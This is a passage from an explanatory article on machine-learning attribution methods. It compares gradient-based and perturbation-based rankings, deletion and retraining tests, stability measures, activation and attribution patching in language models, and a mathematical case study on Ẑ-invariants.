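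The methods disagreed more on a classifier of news articles. For the top 11 words, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. This measure is very strict, because it requires the same word in the same position. The texts averaged about 44 words, so two random rankings would match at a given position only about 2% of the time. Feature agreement, which is easier to interpret, was 0.61 between plain derivatives and gradient times input, whereas random rankings would average about 0.25. High feature agreement means little for the top five of seven COMPAS inputs, because random rankings would average 0.71.

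On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. This difference doesn't show that perturbation methods are more consistent, because LIME and KernelSHAP scored large regions of the picture, while the gradient-based methods scored individual pixels. Integrated gradients also estimates each pixel's contribution to the output, whereas SmoothGrad estimates the output's slope with respect to each pixel.

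Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to researchers and practitioners. In 68% of responses, people judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The study also asked how they resolved such disagreements. In 86% of responses, people either described an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or gave no way of deciding.

### Tests that delete inputs

Measuring how much rankings disagree can't show which one is right, and most trained networks have no known correct ranking to check against. Judging by eye is unreliable because, as Ancona and colleagues point out, people prefer explanations that match their expectations over ones that reflect what the network does.

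The usual test deletes the top-ranked inputs and measures how far the output or accuracy falls. This favours methods that also work by deletion, such as occlusion. If occlusion and the test both replace inputs with zero, no other method can choose a more damaging first input. Occlusion can lose that advantage later, when the joint effects of several deletions matter, as it did on an image of a handwritten 0 that Ancona and colleagues studied.

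Deletion also creates unfamiliar samples, so a fall in accuracy may come from lost information or from the strangeness of the altered pictures. Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, tried to separate the two causes:

1. Blur the highest-ranked pixels and measure the loss of accuracy.
2. Blur the lowest-ranked pixels instead. Any loss caused by the strangeness of these pictures can't exceed the whole loss.
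3. Repeat both steps with rankings borrowed from other, randomly chosen pictures. These rankings contain no information about the picture in question, so any difference between the two losses reflects how disruptive the two patterns of blur are.
4. Add that difference to the loss from step 2. The result is an upper limit on how much of the loss in step 1 comes from strangeness.

Suppose the losses are 10 for the highest-ranked pixels and 1 for the lowest-ranked, and 4 and 3.5 with the borrowed rankings. Strangeness then accounts for at most 1 + (4 − 3.5) = 1.5 of the loss of 10, so missing information accounts for at least 8.5.

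Brocki and Chung applied this to four gradient-based methods on a standard photograph classifier. The upper limits were small enough to rank the methods. All four beat a random ranking. With up to 20% of the pixels blurred, SmoothGrad did best. At 40%, a version of SmoothGrad that squares the derivatives did about as well, but the classifier had already lost most of its accuracy.

The calculation assumes that a pattern of blur is, on average, equally disruptive in every picture. This may be false if blur that follows an object's outline disrupts the network more than the same blur elsewhere. The amount of blur is also a compromise, since light blur leaves most of the information in place and heavy blur looks less natural.

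### Retraining after deletion

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed Remove and Retrain (ROAR) in 2019 to avoid testing a model on samples unlike its training data. The analyst deletes the top-ranked inputs from both the training and test data, trains a new model on what remains, and measures how much accuracy drops. On large image datasets, many popular methods, including plain derivatives and integrated gradients, did no better than random rankings. Averaging squared derivatives over noisy copies of the image did better.

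Plain derivatives and integrated gradients beat random rankings in Brocki and Chung's test, which didn't retrain the network. This is compatible with ROAR's results, because ROAR tests a retrained model instead of the original. For the thermometer model *f* = *x*₁, a ranking that puts *x*₁ first is correct but gets no credit from ROAR, because the retrained model can use *x*₂ instead. ROAR is therefore better suited to finding inputs whose information no other input can supply than to auditing a particular network.

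The deletions can also reveal the correct label. If a method ranks the strokes of a handwritten digit first, deleting them leaves a hole in the shape of the digit, and the new model can learn to identify the digit from the hole. An accurate ranking might then appear to remove very little information. Krishna and colleagues also point out that people often have to explain a model they have no access to, which rules out retraining it.

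### Stability as a substitute for a known answer

Sengupta and colleagues instead measure whether a method's scores stay the same when they arguably should, such as after small amounts of noise, the addition of a redundant input, or retraining that hardly changes the predictions. Their index is

reliability = 1 / (1 + average change in the scores)

so scores that never change get a 1. On brain recordings, movement data, electricity demand and small photographs, they report that gradient-based and Shapley-based methods were often unstable. Measures of the statistical dependence between inputs and outputs were more stable.

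A high index isn't evidence of accuracy, because a method that gives every input the same score in every case would be perfectly reliable by this formula. Measures of statistical dependence also describe a whole dataset, so a small change to one case hardly affects them. A correct description can even lower the index. If retraining makes a model switch from one thermometer to the other, an auditor would want the scores to change, even though the predictions stay the same.

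### Words and components in language models

In a language model, perturbations and gradients can both be used to rank the words in a prompt as well as the model's internal components. Perturbing a word means deleting or replacing it, which produces another piece of text that may be ungrammatical. A gradient instead measures the effect of a tiny change in the list of numbers that represents the word, and the changed list usually doesn't correspond to any word. There is no reason to expect the two rankings to match unless the output changes almost linearly between one word and another.

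Researchers also rank internal components, such as neurons or attention heads, which pass information between words. The perturbation method is called activation patching. It runs the model on one prompt, replaces one component's activation with its value from a second prompt, and records how the output changes. The replacement comes from a real prompt, which avoids an arbitrary baseline of zero, but every component needs its own run. A gradient-based shortcut called attribution patching estimates the change for all the components from a single backward pass:

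estimated change = (activation on the second prompt − activation on the first) × derivative of the output

Kramár and colleagues compared patching with its gradient-based shortcut in 2024 and found that the shortcut missed some important components. One of the two reasons was saturation. An attention head that already gives almost all its weight to one word has a derivative close to zero, even if patching would redirect its attention completely.

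The other reason was cancellation. A component can affect the output directly and also affect it in the opposite direction through later components. Suppose the output is *a* − tanh(*a*), where *a* is the activation and tanh is a curve that levels off at 1. At *a* = 0 the slopes of the two terms are 1 and −1, so the estimated effect of any patch is zero. But patching *a* to 3 raises the output by about 2, because tanh(*a*) levels off while *a* keeps rising.

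AtP*, an improved version of attribution patching, recomputes the attention weights instead of estimating them, and repeats the backward pass with some routes blocked so that opposite effects are less likely to cancel.

Patching the components on a shortlist made with the gradient shortcut catches those that the gradients overrate, but not the ones they miss. Patching a random sample of the unlisted components helps estimate how many were missed. If 300 randomly chosen components all turn out to be unimportant, it is unlikely that more than about 1% of the unlisted ones matter. But 1% of a million neurons is 10,000, so this result doesn't rule out a few crucial omissions.

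### A cross-check in mathematics

Scientists sometimes compute both gradient and permutation scores. In *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants*, Robinson, Harichurn and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise properties of three-dimensional spaces from the first 10,000 coefficients of an infinite series. One task was to identify homology spheres, spaces for which the determinant of an associated matrix is 1 or −1. Another was to tell whether the graph that describes a space is shaped like a star or an H. The networks averaged between 92% and 98% accuracy across classes.

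A ranking of 10,000 coefficients would mean little to a mathematician. The researchers therefore trained a second network to predict each classifier's raw outputs from ten quantities that mathematicians understand, and scored those ten. They repeated the training with different random seeds and averaged the ranks. The top three were:

| Task | Gradient-based | Permutation | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
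| Star or H, spheres only | mean gap, largest coefficient, spread of gaps | mean gap, spread of gaps, leading power | mean gap, spread of gaps, determinant |
| Star or H, other spaces | determinant, smallest eigenvalue, spread of gaps | smallest eigenvalue, determinant, mean eigenvalue | determinant, smallest eigenvalue, spread of gaps |
| Sphere or not | determinant, smallest eigenvalue, largest coefficient | spread of eigenvalues, largest eigenvalue, smallest eigenvalue | smallest eigenvalue, determinant, spread of gaps |

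The gaps are the distances between the powers that appear in the series, and the smallest and largest eigenvalues are those with the smallest and largest magnitude.

All three methods ranked the mean gap first in the spheres-only task. In the last task, the gradient method ranked the determinant first, but permutation did not place it in the top three. Correlation between the inputs may partly explain this difference. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so shuffling it alone can produce combinations of inputs that no matrix has. The second network may also have spread its reliance over several related quantities.

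The scores also describe the second network, an imperfect copy of the classifier. On held-out data, the copy explained 73% of the variance in the classifier's outputs in the first task in the table, 60% in the second and 57% in the third. When the researchers trained a classifier to find spheres among star-shaped graphs only, the copy explained just 19%, and they call the resulting rankings merely suggestive.

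The best evidence about the smallest eigenvalue came from a proof. For star-shaped graphs with three legs, Robinson and colleagues show that

size of the smallest eigenvalue ≤ (size of the determinant) / (*b*₁*b*₂*b*₃)

where *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ are whole numbers that describe the space. For a homology sphere of this kind, the determinant has size 1 and the product is at least 30, so the eigenvalue can't exceed 1/30. Other spaces can have small eigenvalues too, so a classifier that relied on this clue would make some mistakes. The proof establishes that the eigenvalue is informative about these spaces, but whether the original classifier uses it still depends on how well the second network copied it.
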